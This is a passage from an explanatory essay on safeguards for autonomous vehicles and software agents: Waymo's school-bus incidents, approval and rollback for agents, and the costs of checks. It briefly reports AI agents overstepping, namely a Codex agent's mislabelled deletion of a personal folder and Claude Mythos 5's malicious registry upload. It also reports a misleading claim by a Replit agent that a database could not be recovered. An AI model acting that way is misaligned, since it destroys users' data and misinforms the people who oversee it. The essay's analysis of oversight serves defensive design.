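Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into whether the 2025 remedy worked covers 2,895 vehicles.

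Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* says the agency wants to "identify the causes" of the incidents reported after Waymo installed the remedy. The remedy may have corrected the intended fault while other faults led to the same result, as the wrong answer in January did. Keeping the cars off the road during school-bus hours would have prevented the January incident whatever its cause, but it would also have put them out of service for more than eight hours each school day.

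### Approval and rollback for software agents

A developer can require a software agent to get a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. Approval works best when the person has evidence besides the agent's own account. If the agent asks to "delete the temporary folder", a user who wants that folder gone will agree, but in the Codex deletions, the command would have deleted the user's personal folder. The user could notice the mistake if the request showed the folder's full location and the number of files in it, both read directly from the computer.

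Requiring approval for every step would make most agents useless, so developers also need a way to undo mistakes. Rollback restores a system to an earlier saved state. Suppose an approval takes one minute of a person's time and always prevents the harm. If a mistaken deletion would waste eight hours of work, the agent should ask for approval whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 480, or about 0.2 per cent. If rollback can recover everything in five minutes, the agent needs to ask only when that chance is above 20 per cent.

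The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, or one mistaken command could destroy it along with the files. Somebody also has to know that the backup exists and check that it works. Jason Lemkin's agent on Replit told him that he could not recover his database, although the platform had a rollback feature.

Rollback cannot undo actions outside the system it covers. For example, removing Claude Mythos 5's malicious upload from the public registry could not undo what the software had already done on other people's systems. Sending an email or making a payment poses the same problem. The check on these actions has to happen before the agent takes them, and the developer can also deny the agent permission to take them.

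Nogueira and colleagues mention an older technique called a recovery block, in which a program tests a result before accepting it and tries an alternative if the test fails. A coding agent could use the same idea when moving files by copying them, confirming that the copies are in the new folder, and only then deleting the originals. This would have protected Anuraag Gupta's files.

### What the checks cost

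A check that rarely gives a false alarm can still give many across a large fleet. In a fleet that drives as far as Waymo's, a monitor that wrongly stops a car once every 10,000 miles would cause about 42 needless stops a day, some of which might lead to rear-end collisions. Engineers who want fewer needless stops may raise the alarm's threshold or make the car wait for confirmation, as Uber's engineers did with a one-second delay.

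People also tend to become less careful when a machine is usually right. Suppose one in 1,000 of the commands an agent proposes is harmful, and a careful reviewer misses one in 100 of the harmful ones. Then one in 100,000 proposed commands is harmful and gets approved. If the reviewer approves half of all commands without reading them, that rate rises to about one in 2,000, so review only halves the risk, though the developer may still believe that a person checks every command.

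The Patriot crews, whom the Army had trained to trust their software, had a similar problem. One partial remedy is to have people judge the raw evidence before they see the machine's conclusion, as missile-warning officers can when sensor data reach them directly. Another is to ask for approval less often, so that each request gets more attention. Neither helps much if people have only a few seconds to decide, or if the request leaves out a fact they need.

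Extra checks can themselves fail, and Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable overall because it adds components. Checks may also interfere with one another. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking partly to avoid such interference, which removed a safeguard that might have prevented the death in Tempe.

A safeguard can also cause harm if it acts on a wrong estimate. Boeing added MCAS to help pilots avoid a stall, but bad sensor readings made it push two aircraft towards the ground. Waymo's rule against holding up buses was harmless until an update to the forecasting software made the cars too quick to classify themselves as in the way. Developers therefore need to retest their safeguards whenever they change the software that supplies the estimates.
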